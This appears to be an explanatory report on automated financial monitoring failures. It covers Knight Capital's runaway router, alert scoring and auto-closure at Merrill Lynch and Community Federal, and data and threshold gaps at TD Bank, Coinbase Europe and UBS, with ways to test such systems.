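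Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits and produced no automatic warnings about the firm's exposure. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

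Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under its market access rule.

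### What US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted that rule in 2010, and it applied to Knight on the day of the failure. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have erroneous prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

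The rule lets the broker choose appropriate limits. Before it took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and a list of existing controls was unlikely to show this.

EU rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about stopping an algorithm. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and must set pre-trade limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages it sends to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, software must disable a strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on, and a limit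 of that kind might well have stopped Power Peg.

The EU regulation also requires staff to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. Compliance staff must either have access to the stop switch or be able at all times to reach somebody who does. Orders normally go out within microseconds. If a limit blocks one that the firm still wants to send, risk staff must check it and a designated person must authorise it before the firm can override the limit, which it may do only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

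Trading venues in the EU must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply. Each venue sets its own triggers, and the EU has no market-wide halt like the American one.

### What makes a stop switch usable

Knight's staff had information about the fault 89 minutes before the market opened, but none of the 97 emails indicated that it was urgent. A warning has to reach somebody who is expected to respond, and it should identify the system at fault and the limit it has broken. Payment firms also have trouble responding in time. PYMNTS's *Fast Money Needs Faster Fraud Checks* reports that nearly half of firms can't detect suspicious activity in real time or within minutes, so they would often use a stop switch too late.

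Somebody must also have the authority to use the switch before anyone has found the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, the decision is hard for one employee to make. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it for a false alarm would have delayed many customers' orders. A written instruction to disconnect whenever unexplained positions exceed a set amount, and to investigate afterwards, would make most of that decision in advance.

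The system must also be able to stop safely. An instant payment system can, because the payer's bank returns the money if the transfer doesn't complete. A trading firm that stops halfway may have bought shares but not yet made the sale meant to offset the risk. Somebody then has to close the position by hand, possibly at a loss. Knight's team evidently thought that removing the new code would make the router safer, but the earlier version contained the fault. Restoring old software can leave a faulty system running, so a firm should test both its rollback and its shutdown before it needs them.

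People at Knight had more time to intervene than the speed of its orders suggests. No one could have stopped any particular trade, but the fault lasted about 45 minutes and cost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would probably have avoided most of the loss. An automatic limit could have acted within seconds, before anyone had seen the problem.

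The same is true of instant payments that form part of a series. If 40 victims pay the same fraudster's account over three hours, an analyst can't stop the first payment in the ten seconds it takes to complete. But if the third payment triggers a warning and she blocks the account within 15 minutes, most of the other victims will keep their money.

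## Alerts that software scores or closes before an investigator sees them

An analyst who blocks a fraudster's account after the third payment can still protect later victims. Money laundering investigators, however, usually look at an account weeks after the activity, long after the money has moved. They can decide whether to report the customer and whether the bank should keep the account open, but only for activity that reaches them, and at some banks software selects which activity does.

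### From a transaction to a report

A monitoring scenario is a rule that describes one pattern of suspicious activity and the amounts and periods that trigger an alert, such as five cash deposits of $9,500 in a week. In the process FinCEN described in 2020, an employee checks each alert soon after the software raises it and discards the harmless ones. A bank can also run alerts through more software before an employee sees them.

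Bank of America did this with a system called Event Processor, which its brokerage subsidiary, Merrill Lynch, also relied on. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), a settlement with Merrill, describes how it worked:

| Step | What happened | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Activity matched a monitoring scenario, or an employee referred a concern | Software, or the employee |
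| Alert | The alert became an "event" in Event Processor | Software |
| Grouping | Event Processor combined events into an "Event Group" | Software |
| Score | It gave the group a number of points | Software |
| Case | It sent groups with 20 points or more for investigation | Software |
| Investigation | An investigator examined the case | A person |
| Report | The firm filed a suspicious activity report or decided not to | A person |

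A person first judged the facts of an automatic alert during the investigation. Staff had only chosen the cut-off of 20 in advance.

Employees could also refer customers, for example one who seemed to be depositing somebody else's cash. A person had already judged the facts in a referral, but it still went into Event Processor along with the automatic alerts. The SEC mentions no exemption for referrals, so it appears that an employee's suspicion could go uninvestigated because the referral's group scored 19.

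Grouping is sensible because an investigator who sees three weak warnings together may notice a pattern that none reveals alone. Suppose a customer's transfer abroad scores 8 points and a run of cash deposits two months later scores 7. In this invented example, the scores are added, and the total of 15 is too low to trigger an investigation. If a third event adds 6 points, the total reaches 21 and an investigator receives all three events together.

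If a group of events had not become a case after 13 months, its 13-month-old events "retired" without investigation and the newer ones formed a new group. Suppose one event in March 2021 scored 12 and a related one in May 2022 scored 10. Together they would have made a case, but the first had retired in April 2022, so the new group had only 10 points.

Retirement was a form of auto-closure, in which software closes an alert without a person examining it. No human review or software check had found the March event harmless. A launderer who moved money once every 14 months could have stayed below the cut-off indefinitely.

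### What Merrill's tests showed

Bank of America and Merrill regularly reviewed samples of groups that scored below the cut-off of 20 and estimated their "SAR Yield", the share that would have led to a suspicious activity report if investigated. From at least April 2020, certain groups below the cut-off had high estimated yields. The firms did not change the cut-off until December 2023.

At Merrill, some of these uninvestigated groups were more likely to lead to a report than some of the groups that scored 20 or more, which investigators did examine. This is harder to defend than a high yield alone, because a bank with too few investigators might otherwise argue that its cut-off at least gave them the most suspicious cases.

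Moving the cut-off is an inefficient way to fix a score that ranks cases badly. Suppose one kind of group scores 14 and has a yield of 40%, while another scores 24 and has a yield of 15%. Lowering the cut-off to 14 would bring in the first kind, along with everything else that scores between 14 and 19. Giving the first kind more points would add fewer investigations. The SEC says that the firms lowered the cut-off, but not whether they changed the scoring. It also doesn't publish the yields or explain how Event Processor assigned points, so outsiders can't tell how well the score worked overall.

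Merrill failed to report activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars, including transfers with no apparent lawful purpose, large round sums, and cash transactions that customers seemed to have split up to avoid reporting rules. Some of it involved people the firm had already reported or reviewed, which one would expect to raise a score considerably.

The law requires a broker to report certain transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they are connected with crime or have no apparent lawful purpose. Although a sample can't show which of the unexamined customers are suspicious, the SEC concluded that the results gave Merrill reason to suspect that certain low-scoring groups would lead to reports. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested this reasoning.

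One objection is that if regulators use test results against firms, they could discourage testing, since a firm that never samples has no results to use. U.S. Bank stopped its tests below the threshold in 2012 but was still penalized. Regulators can reduce the incentive not to test by requiring the tests, as the OCC later did at Bank of America.

Merrill paid $7.5 million. In setting the terms, the SEC took into account that the firms had re-examined old groups below the cut-off, which led Merrill to file numerous late reports. Bank of America told Private Banker International, a trade publication, that it maintains "rigorous anti-money laundering practices".

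This was the third time since 2017 that Merrill had settled SEC charges over missing reports. The second, in 2023, had a simpler cause. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch smacked with $12 million penalty for reporting violations* says the firm had used a reporting threshold of $25,000 instead of $5,000 for suspicious transactions in which it couldn't identify a suspect. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, counted nearly 1,500 missing reports. According to the SEC (2023), the failures lasted from 2009 to late 2019.

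### The orders against Bank of America

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already criticised how Bank of America decided which alerts to investigate. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) with the bank found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for those decisions. It also found that the bank had not devoted enough resources to investigations.

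The order doesn't say that the bank, like U.S. Bank, kept its cut-off high because it lacked investigators. But a high cut-off and a shortage of investigators can hide each other, because a small team looks large enough when it has fewer alerts to review.

Bank of America neither admitted nor denied these findings. The Wealth Advisor quoted a spokesperson who said the bank had been making improvements over the past year and was well placed to carry out the order.

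The OCC was much less positive in October 2026. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports its finding that the bank had completed few of the significant steps needed for an effective programme. The bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators. It was still failing to do so more than a year after the 2024 order, so lowering the Event Processor cut-off in December 2023 evidently hadn't been enough.

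The OCC also found that a gap in monitoring had allowed the bank to process potential trade-based money laundering, in which criminals disguise transfers as payments for goods. If those transactions never raised an alert, changing the cut-off would not have brought them to an investigator. The bank's internal auditors had missed long-standing problems that the OCC's examiners later found.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, also from October 2026, covers January 2018 to July 2025. In this settlement, Bank of America admitted the facts and that it had willfully broken the law. Under the civil law that FinCEN enforces, "willfully" can mean with reckless disregard or willful blindness, so the bank did not admit that it intended to break the law.

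According to *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026), the bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. More than $1 billion of that involved risks the government treats as priorities, including Chinese money-laundering networks. FinCEN has ordered the bank to work with an outside firm to find and report suspicious transactions that went undetected, so the total may rise.

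In *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*, Brown (2026) reports that officials accused the bank of putting revenue first while limiting its compliance resources. The bank had at times relied on law enforcement and other outsiders to identify suspicious activity.

At Merrill, Event Processor applied the cut-off that people had given it. The firms had test results showing what the system missed, but they left the cut-off unchanged for more than three and a half years. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* rightly concludes that banks need empowered investigators and proper oversight of their monitoring technology, but "overreliance" describes this case poorly.

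### How the penalties overlap

The four penalties of 2026 are easy to add up wrongly:

| Agency | Penalty | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, June | $7.5 million | Separate; Merrill paid it |
| OCC, October | $750 million | Counts towards FinCEN's penalty |
| FinCEN, October | $1.2 billion | Includes the OCC's $750 million, leaving $450 million |
| OFAC, October | $11.6 million | Separate; for apparent sanctions violations |

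The October penalties total a little over $1.21 billion, the figure the U.S. Treasury gives. Some headlines put the total at $1.96 billion because they count the OCC's $750 million twice. FinCEN's largest penalty against a bank is still the $1.3 billion it imposed on TD Bank, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities*.

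OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces American sanctions, settled with the bank over 475 apparent violations. Poorly calibrated alerts contributed to some of them by letting people under sanctions make payments and withdraw money. A working alert might have stopped those transactions, whereas banks normally file a suspicious activity report after a transaction has gone through.

Bank of America responded in October that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime. It described its team as "far along with" the work its regulators wanted. This seems to conflict with the OCC's finding that the bank had completed few of the significant steps, though the bank may have been counting unfinished work.

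### Community Federal's automatic closures

Event Processor left low-scoring groups to expire. Community Federal Savings Bank, a small bank in Woodhaven, New York, used software that closed alerts outright. The bank processes payments for financial technology companies, and its partners include Wise and Crypto.com (American Banker, *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*).

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2026) with Community Federal, announced in May 2026, found that the bank's payments business had grown significantly since 2020 but that the bank had not adequately adjusted its alert thresholds to the new risks. The system that triaged the resulting alerts then closed alerts that should have gone for further review, because of deficiencies in its logic, data and methodology. According to the order, the system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", but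 the order does not give the percentage or the number of alerts closed wrongly.

Failures to raise alerts and mistakes in closing them compound. If a bank's detection scenarios raise alerts on 60% of reportable activity and its triage system wrongly closes half of those alerts, investigators see only 30% of reportable activity. Improving the triage system alone could not raise that share above 60%.

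A high closure rate is not in itself a sign of a bad system, since most alerts don't lead to a report. Suppose two banks each have 10,000 alerts, of which 400 are reportable, and each bank's software closes 9,000:

| | Careful triage | Poor triage |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable alerts closed | 20 | 300 |
| Reportable alerts left for investigators | 380 | 100 |
| Share of remaining alerts that are reportable | 38% | 10% |

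Even the poor system raises the share of reportable alerts among those investigators see from 4% to 10%. The bank's investigators would probably welcome it because they would waste less time, and managers could mistake this for success even though the software had closed three-quarters of the reportable alerts.

Community Federal's internal auditor failed to identify the weaknesses and did not effectively test high-risk areas. The OCC also found that the bank didn't understand the businesses of some customers in its payments operation. That would make triage harder, because someone has to know what a customer normally does before deciding that an unusual payment is harmless.

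The OCC required Community Federal to adopt monitoring suited to its risks, handle alerts promptly and effectively, and have an independent review find activity that it should have reported. It did not order the bank to stop closing alerts automatically. Community Federal neither admitted nor denied the findings, and a spokesperson told American Banker that the repairs were "well underway". The law firm Bradley's *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026) advises banks to expand their compliance programmes in step with their business.

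### The case for automatic triage

Banks want software to close alerts because of the workload. The Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 American banks, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that contributed to a report was probably somewhat higher than 4%, because one report can draw on several alerts.

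At ten minutes per alert, an invented but modest figure, checking 16 million alerts would take about 2.7 million hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 1,500 people. If software could safely close half the alerts, about 740 of those people could move to harder cases.

A much higher share of assembled cases leads to a report; FinCEN used a figure of 42%. Much of the sorting therefore happens between alert and case, whether staff or software does it. Good software could sort faster and treat identical facts consistently. Fewer employees would also read through the finances of customers who had done nothing wrong.

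The savings are easier to measure than the errors, because investigators can complain about alerts the software wrongly kept open but never see the ones it wrongly closed. Like a fraud model, a triage model trained on staff's past decisions can repeat their mistakes.

The low share of alerts that lead to reports is therefore a strong reason to sort them, but a weaker reason to let software close them for good. A bank could use the same score to decide which alerts staff read first. That would save less time than closing alerts automatically, and it would work only if staff eventually read the rest.

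### AI agents that investigate and write

In 2025 and 2026, software companies were selling banks AI agents for this work, which are programs built on language models that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Given an alert, an agent can collect the customer's transactions and earlier alerts, search for news about the people involved, compare the activity with the bank's written procedures, and draft a conclusion. It can also draft the narrative section of a suspicious activity report, which explains what happened and why it is suspicious.

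How much this changes human review depends on how the draft is used. If an investigator reads the records and the agent only writes up her decision, she still judges the facts. If the agent recommends closing an alert and an employee must approve, the employee still makes the decision, but much of what she knows about the case may come from the agent's summary. If the agent closes the alert itself, no person judges the facts, as with Event Processor's retired events.

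FinCEN estimates that reviewing a case takes 20 minutes and recording a decision not to report it takes another 25. An agent that wrote up the investigator's reasons could save up to 25 of those 45 minutes without making any decision about the customer. In practice it would save less, because somebody has to check the text.

An agent's mistakes are also harder to spot than those of a numerical score. A score of 14 contains almost no information about the customer, so an investigator has to look at the records. An agent might write a fluent paragraph saying that the deposits match the customer's restaurant business, even if he sold the restaurant last year. The investigator can check that statement if she thinks to, but she is less likely to notice a transfer that the agent left out. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence,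 could make her more likely to miss both kinds of error.

A useful trial of an agent that closes alerts would have experienced investigators examine the same alerts from the original records, without seeing the agent's conclusions, and would count how many reportable alerts the agent closed. If the agent also drafts reports, the investigators would need to check each factual statement and look for important omissions. Sellers' figures for time saved don't show whether an agent is good enough to close alerts, and neither does a high rate of agreement with past decisions. At the two invented banks, 96% of alerts are harmless, so an agent that closed every alert would agree with a perfect investigator 96% of the time while missing every reportable one.

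Some banks may have a second agent check the first, which could catch arithmetic errors or statements that the records don't support. The check is weaker if both agents use the same model or the same incomplete data, because they may then make the same mistake. For example, if the bank never recorded that the customer sold his restaurant, neither agent can detect the sale.

### What a sound auto-closure rule would need to show

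A bank should first be able to explain why the alerts a rule closes are harmless. Suppose a scenario flags large deposits and a customer's annual bonus triggers it. Software could close the alert if the money came from her known employer, in the usual month, and in an amount consistent with her salary. An investigator could check every part of that explanation, but could not do the same if the only reason given were that the group of alerts scored below 20.

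The software must also have the information the rule depends on. The OCC's 2024 order requires Bank of America to have its monitoring systems' data, models and thresholds independently validated periodically, to confirm that the systems capture every transaction they are meant to cover. The bank must also identify activity that automated monitoring does not cover and examine it by other means.

Next, the bank needs to know how many reportable alerts the rule closes, which it can estimate by having investigators review a sample. It needs the error rate for each type of alert as well as the overall rate. Suppose the rule closes 10,000 alerts a month, of which 30 are reportable, an error rate of 0.3%. If 25 of the 30 are among only 500 alerts about trade payments, the rate for those is 5%, higher than the 4% of all alerts that are reportable in the earlier example. The bank should send the trade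 alerts to investigators and could reasonably keep closing the rest.

Separating types of alert also helps with a legal difficulty. Banks must report each transaction that they have reason to suspect, and the law doesn't set a permitted number of misses. Any rule that closes thousands of alerts will probably close a few that an investigator would have reported. The SEC's case against Merrill concerned "certain" low-scoring groups with high yields, and the SEC did not find that the firm should have investigated every group below 20. A bank is therefore in a much better position if its misses are rare and scattered than if it knows which type of alert contains them and keeps closing alerts of that type.

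The software should also reopen a closed alert if new information makes the original event look suspicious, even after 13 months. Banks can't keep every alert active forever, but they can let a new alert trigger a search of closed alerts about the same customer.

A rule may stop working when the business changes, as Community Federal's growth in payments shows. The OCC's order with Bank of America requires regular testing and a documented method for adjusting thresholds when the bank enters a new line of business. The board must receive reports of every failure that kept potentially suspicious activity from further review, along with the corrective action and evidence that the action worked.

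Banks must also commit to acting on the results. Bank of America and Merrill found the problem through their existing testing programme. Before testing begins, a bank could decide what error rate would suspend automatic closure for a type of alert, and name the person who must suspend it. If the two firms had done this in 2020, either the high-yield groups would have gone to investigators that year, or someone would have had to take responsibility for deciding not to send them.

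## When written controls and running systems differ

Merrill's staff could sample low-scoring alerts because Event Processor had recorded them. At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, most transactions never entered the monitoring system, so they produced no alerts to score or sample. The bank did have written policies, a qualified officer in charge and a yearly assessment of what its system covered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), which sets out the criminal charges against the bank's American holding company, states that elements of the programme "appeared adequate on paper".

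### TD Bank's missing transaction codes

TD's monitoring scenarios selected transactions by code, so if a type of payment had no suitable code, no scenario could raise an alert about it. FinCEN found in 2024 that the system lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transactions. The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network carries American wages, bill payments and many transfers from apps such as Venmo. The system also did not monitor most cheques.

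According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 2018 and April 2024. That was 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. Many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk, such as salary payments, so these percentages don't measure how much crime the bank missed.

Some staff knew about the gap by 2012, when they proposed a monitoring scenario for domestic ACH payments and a senior manager rejected it. The bank's 2017 coverage assessment correctly recorded that there was "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later assessments reported that the system covered ACH, but this was true only of international payments, a small part of the total. Anyone comparing the 2017 assessment with a later one would have concluded that the bank had closed the gap.

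FinCEN says the mistake lasted because the bank never mapped or tested which types of transaction its system covered. The officer responsible for the programme had left subordinates to review and approve the bank's assessments of money-laundering risk. When internal auditors tested the assessment process, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff used them properly.

The bank's risk ratings were no more reliable. In 2017 TD gave a high-risk rating to a group of products that included ACH. In 2018 it cut the ACH rating to medium without recording a reason. After a regulator identified the monitoring gap, the bank said it had historically rated ACH payments as low-risk, but it later couldn't find any document to support this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD raised domestic ACH to medium in 2012 and kept it there. That history may differ from the 2017 and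 2018 ratings because the products were grouped differently, but neither matches what the bank told its regulator.

### Wire-transfer thresholds for Zelle payments

Zelle lets customers of American banks send each other money from their phones. TD launched it for personal accounts in 2017 and in 2020 added it to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios raised an alert if an account received at least $10,000, or sent at least $9,000, within five business days. But TD limited Zelle payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days.

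The U.S. Department of Justice says the scenarios screened for activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". A customer could still have triggered the $9,000 rule by sending $2,500 on each of four consecutive days, using up a month's allowance. A customer who sent $300 every day for a month would also have moved $9,000, but would not have triggered the rule because no five-day total would have exceeded $1,500. From 2017 to 2023, TD's customers made about 300 million Zelle payments worth over $75 billion, an average of about $250 each. The bank expected the two scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

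In July 2021, TD executives told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. The statement was literally true, and the thresholds in use were the ones the bank had chosen.

In August 2020 the bank dropped a plan to add Zelle to some terrorist-financing scenarios because an analysis predicted too many alerts. That October, staff requested a new scenario for frequent small payments. Analysis of the request took until November 2021, when managers said that developing new scenarios was "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. The scenario went live in February 2023.

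In May 2021, an analyst investigating possible human trafficking found that many of the accounts involved used Zelle or similar services. A TD employee had noticed the activity and referred it, but the software had raised no alerts.

### Years without new scenarios

In late 2016, TD began upgrading its monitoring software and paused all changes to its scenarios. It expected to finish by October 2017 but took until December 2019. It then decided to consider a different supplier and added no scenarios to the old system for another four years, apart from late exceptions such as the one for Zelle. According to FinCEN, staff proposed six scenarios between 2017 and 2021, and the bank introduced none of them in those years.

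Freezing changes during a software migration is sensible for a few weeks, because engineers need a stable system to copy. If the freeze lasts several years, the bank's products and money launderers' methods change while the scenarios stay the same.

TD could still make some changes, mainly ones that reduced work. Managers approved changes to scenarios for high-risk countries only if the changes "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add them. One review found that adding every high-risk country to the cash-machine scenarios would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%.

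In 2011 managers switched off a scenario for large cash deposits by businesses. The change was meant to be temporary, but the scenario stayed off for at least a decade. If left on, it would have produced more than 150 alerts about a group of supposed precious-metals companies that moved roughly $200 million through the bank.

TD's testing also differed from what its managers described. In 2018 the compliance officer told an oversight committee that TD examined activity below the threshold of each scenario, and that another bank, almost certainly U.S. Bank, had stopped doing so. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD had also effectively stopped by then. It tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios between 2018 and 2022.

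TD learned the size of the coverage gap in 2023, when it compared its old system with the planned replacement. One presentation showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month, an increase of 123%. Executives received at least four such presentations in about six months, along with an estimate that the bank would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. The bank didn't start to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gap.

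In its $1.3 billion settlement with FinCEN, TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. FinCEN also ordered a review of the bank's data governance, the first it had imposed, to find the root causes of the gaps.

### Coinbase Europe's configuration faults

Coinbase Europe, an Irish subsidiary of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, relied on a monitoring system run by an American sister company, Coinbase Inc. The system applied 21 rules. Five of them checked the blockchain addresses in a transaction, which work rather like account numbers, against lists of addresses linked to high-risk activity.

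The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) describes three configuration faults that stopped the system from matching some transactions with those lists. The faults affected 30,442,437 transactions worth about €176 billion between April 2021 and April 2022, or 31% of Coinbase Europe's transactions in that period. The other 16 rules still worked, so the system partly monitored these transactions.

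| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The faults began |
| August 2021 | Coinbase Inc. found the first fault and fixed it within about two weeks |
| April 2022 | An outside reviewer found the other two, and Coinbase Inc. fixed them in three weeks |
| August 2022 | Coinbase Inc. finished rescreening the transactions, and 184,790 needed review |
| May 2023 | Staff began the review |
| November 2023 | Coinbase Europe told the central bank about the faults |
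| March 2024 | Staff had reviewed about 93% of the transactions |
| March 2025 | Staff finished the review |

In The Block's *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million* (2025), the company emphasises that it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of discovering them. The dates support this, but the fixes applied only to new transactions. Checking the old ones took almost three more years, including about nine months between the rescreening and the start of the review.

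The checks led to 2,708 late suspicious transaction reports, covering transactions worth over €13 million. That was about one report for every 68 transactions that needed review. The suspicions included ransomware, scams and child sexual abuse material. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction. The Central Bank of Ireland can't say whether any of the transactions resulted in a crime.

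Coinbase Europe also had an ordinary backlog of alerts, caused by a surge in customers. It disclosed the backlog when it applied to register with the central bank in 2022, before it knew about the faults. Coinbase Inc. sent it a document describing them in February 2023, and by May its senior managers knew there was a problem. In August the company still told the central bank that growth in customers and transactions explained its late alerts.

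More staff could have cleared the backlog sooner and shortened the review once the rescreening was finished, but they couldn't have examined alerts that the faulty rules never created. The central bank fined the company €21,464,734, and the High Court has confirmed the sanctions.

### UBS's missing wires

In 2018 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, $14.5 million, partly for failing to monitor foreign-currency wires properly. The firm, which had promised to repair its monitoring, expected to have a new automated system by mid-2019. It introduced one in March 2021, but that system also missed some of the wires.

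Staff had connected the system to a partial data feed instead of the complete end-of-day one. The payments team had also changed the label on some wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", so those wires never reached the system. The system had no exception queue, a list of records that software can't process, so staff didn't see that wires were missing. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign-currency wires were missing and roughly another 12% lacked some details of the other party. FINRA found that about 33% of these wires were missing in one category of retail accounts.

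UBS produced monthly reports on its monitoring model's performance, and none identified a problem. Tests limited to the wires a model receives can't reveal that others are missing, and no group at the firm was responsible for tracing the data back to its source.

Between January 2019 and June 2023, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires worth over $10.5 billion, including wires that predated the new system. The SEC found that the firm's late reports covered about $250 million of suspicious transactions, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*. UBS admitted FinCEN's findings.

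### Which causes more reviewers could have fixed

The failures at the three firms had five kinds of cause:

| Cause | Example | What could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data never connected | Domestic ACH payments at TD; the partial feed at UBS | Connecting the data and checking that all of it arrives |
| Configuration error | Address matching at Coinbase; the changed label at UBS | Correcting the software and rescreening old transactions |
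| Threshold unsuited to the product | Zelle at TD | A scenario based on Zelle's limits and typical payments |
| Frozen changes | The paused cash scenario at TD | An end date for the freeze, and other checks until then |
| Known gap left alone for cost | High-risk countries at TD | Money for the extra alerts, and a decision to add the countries |

Hiring more people to review alerts could not have fixed any of the first four, because the missing transactions produced few or no alerts. In the fifth, TD's managers were avoiding extra alerts because of the work involved, so a larger team might have removed their objection, but somebody would still have had to add the countries.

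TD never connected its domestic ACH payments to its monitoring system. Staff had known this since at least 2012, but the bank repeatedly declined to act. Connecting the payments without adding staff would have added to a backlog that was already more than 70,000 alerts in 2018.

Reviewers can help find a gap if somebody follows up on what they notice. Before UBS introduced its new system, investigators sometimes received alerts about wires from types of account that their report wasn't supposed to cover. They closed the alerts as "generated in error", and the firm never confirmed that another control covered such wires. If an investigator had asked where the firm monitored those wires, it might have found the problem years earlier.

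These cases can't show how common such gaps are, because regulators publish orders about firms whose controls have failed. A bank that notices a missing feed in the first week and repairs it may leave no public record, and a bank whose gap nobody has found leaves none. But the cases show that large, closely supervised firms can have serious gaps for years, as UBS did even after a previous penalty for the same weakness.

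### Testing a claim that people review every high-risk case

Suppose a bank's policy states that a person reviews every high-risk transfer before the money leaves, and a report to its board puts compliance at 95%. The policy defines a high-risk transfer as one that scores 70 or more. It defines a review as an employee opening the case and recording a decision. A tester examines one day's transfers. (The bank and all its figures are invented.)

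She starts with the payment ledger, because it records every transfer that left the bank whether or not the monitoring system received it. The ledger contains 200,000 transfers and the scoring system's log contains 190,000. When she matches the two records by transaction number, she finds that 8,800 of the missing transfers came from a new app for small businesses. The other 1,200 failed to load because a field was blank.

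Comparing transaction totals is not enough to show that a monitoring system received every transaction, because 500 duplicates can offset 500 omissions. A reviewer also has to check that the details match. In June 2023, TD found that 7.31% of its outgoing international wires had "US" in the country field instead of their real destination. The wires had reached the monitoring system, but its scenarios for high-risk countries could not detect the ones going to those countries.

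Next, she exports the settings from the live system and compares them with the approved ones. The risk committee approved a cut-off of 70, but the live cut-off is 75. An engineer raised it during a busy weekend in March and nobody changed it back. Of the 190,000 scored transfers, 1,500 scored 70 or more, but 600 of those scored below 75 and went through without review.

For the remaining 900, she compares the times at which the software created the case, an employee opened it, the employee recorded a decision and the money left:

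| Result | Transfers scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|
| Employee decided before the money left | 720 |
| Employee decided after the money left | 135 |
| Software released the payment and closed the case unopened | 45 |
| No case created because the live cut-off was 75 | 600 |
| Total | 1,500 |

The board's 95% figure counts 855 reviews out of 900 cases, including late reviews. The policy was followed for 720 of 1,500 high-risk transfers, or 48%. If high-risk transfers were as common among the 10,000 transfers the system never scored as among those it did, there would be about 79 more, and the figure would fall to roughly 46%. The bank can replace that estimate with a real count by scoring those 10,000 transfers now.

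Timestamps can show that a review came too late, but not whether it was careful. If employees made 90 of the 720 decisions within five seconds of opening the case, the tester should ask whether they read anything.

She then replays known cases through a copy of the system that uses the live settings. Of 40 confirmed frauds from earlier months, 31 score 75 or more, five score between 70 and 74, and four score below 70. Restoring the approved cut-off would send five more to staff. The other four would still not reach them, so the bank's definition of high risk may be too narrow. Some of the known cases should come from complaints and police inquiries, not just from old alerts. At Coinbase, replaying transactions with known high-risk addresses would probably have exposed the faults.

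A replay starts inside the monitoring system, so it can't show whether a new payment would reach it. To check that, the tester plants cases by sending payments designed to score about 90 between accounts the bank controls, through every app and channel. The two she sends through the small-business app leave without an alert, which confirms the gap she found in the ledger. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, but a manager must be able to stop one from becoming a report to the authorities.

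Planting test cases also reveals thresholds that are correctly installed but badly chosen. At TD, a comparison of approved and live settings would have shown nothing wrong with the Zelle scenarios. A tester trying to trigger them would have found that she had to send almost a month's allowance within a week.

The bank should repeat the tests after it launches a product, replaces a data feed or changes a label. New York already requires much of this from institutions covered by its transaction-monitoring rule, Part 504. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) lists the required tests, which institutions must run before and after a monitoring system goes live. Where relevant, the tests cover data mapping, transaction codes, scenario logic, and data inputs and outputs. Under the same rule, institutions must also transfer data completely and accurately from its source to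 any automated monitoring system.

### What US model-risk guidance covers

Federal guidance is less specific about data feeds. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice from a model's design to its daily use.

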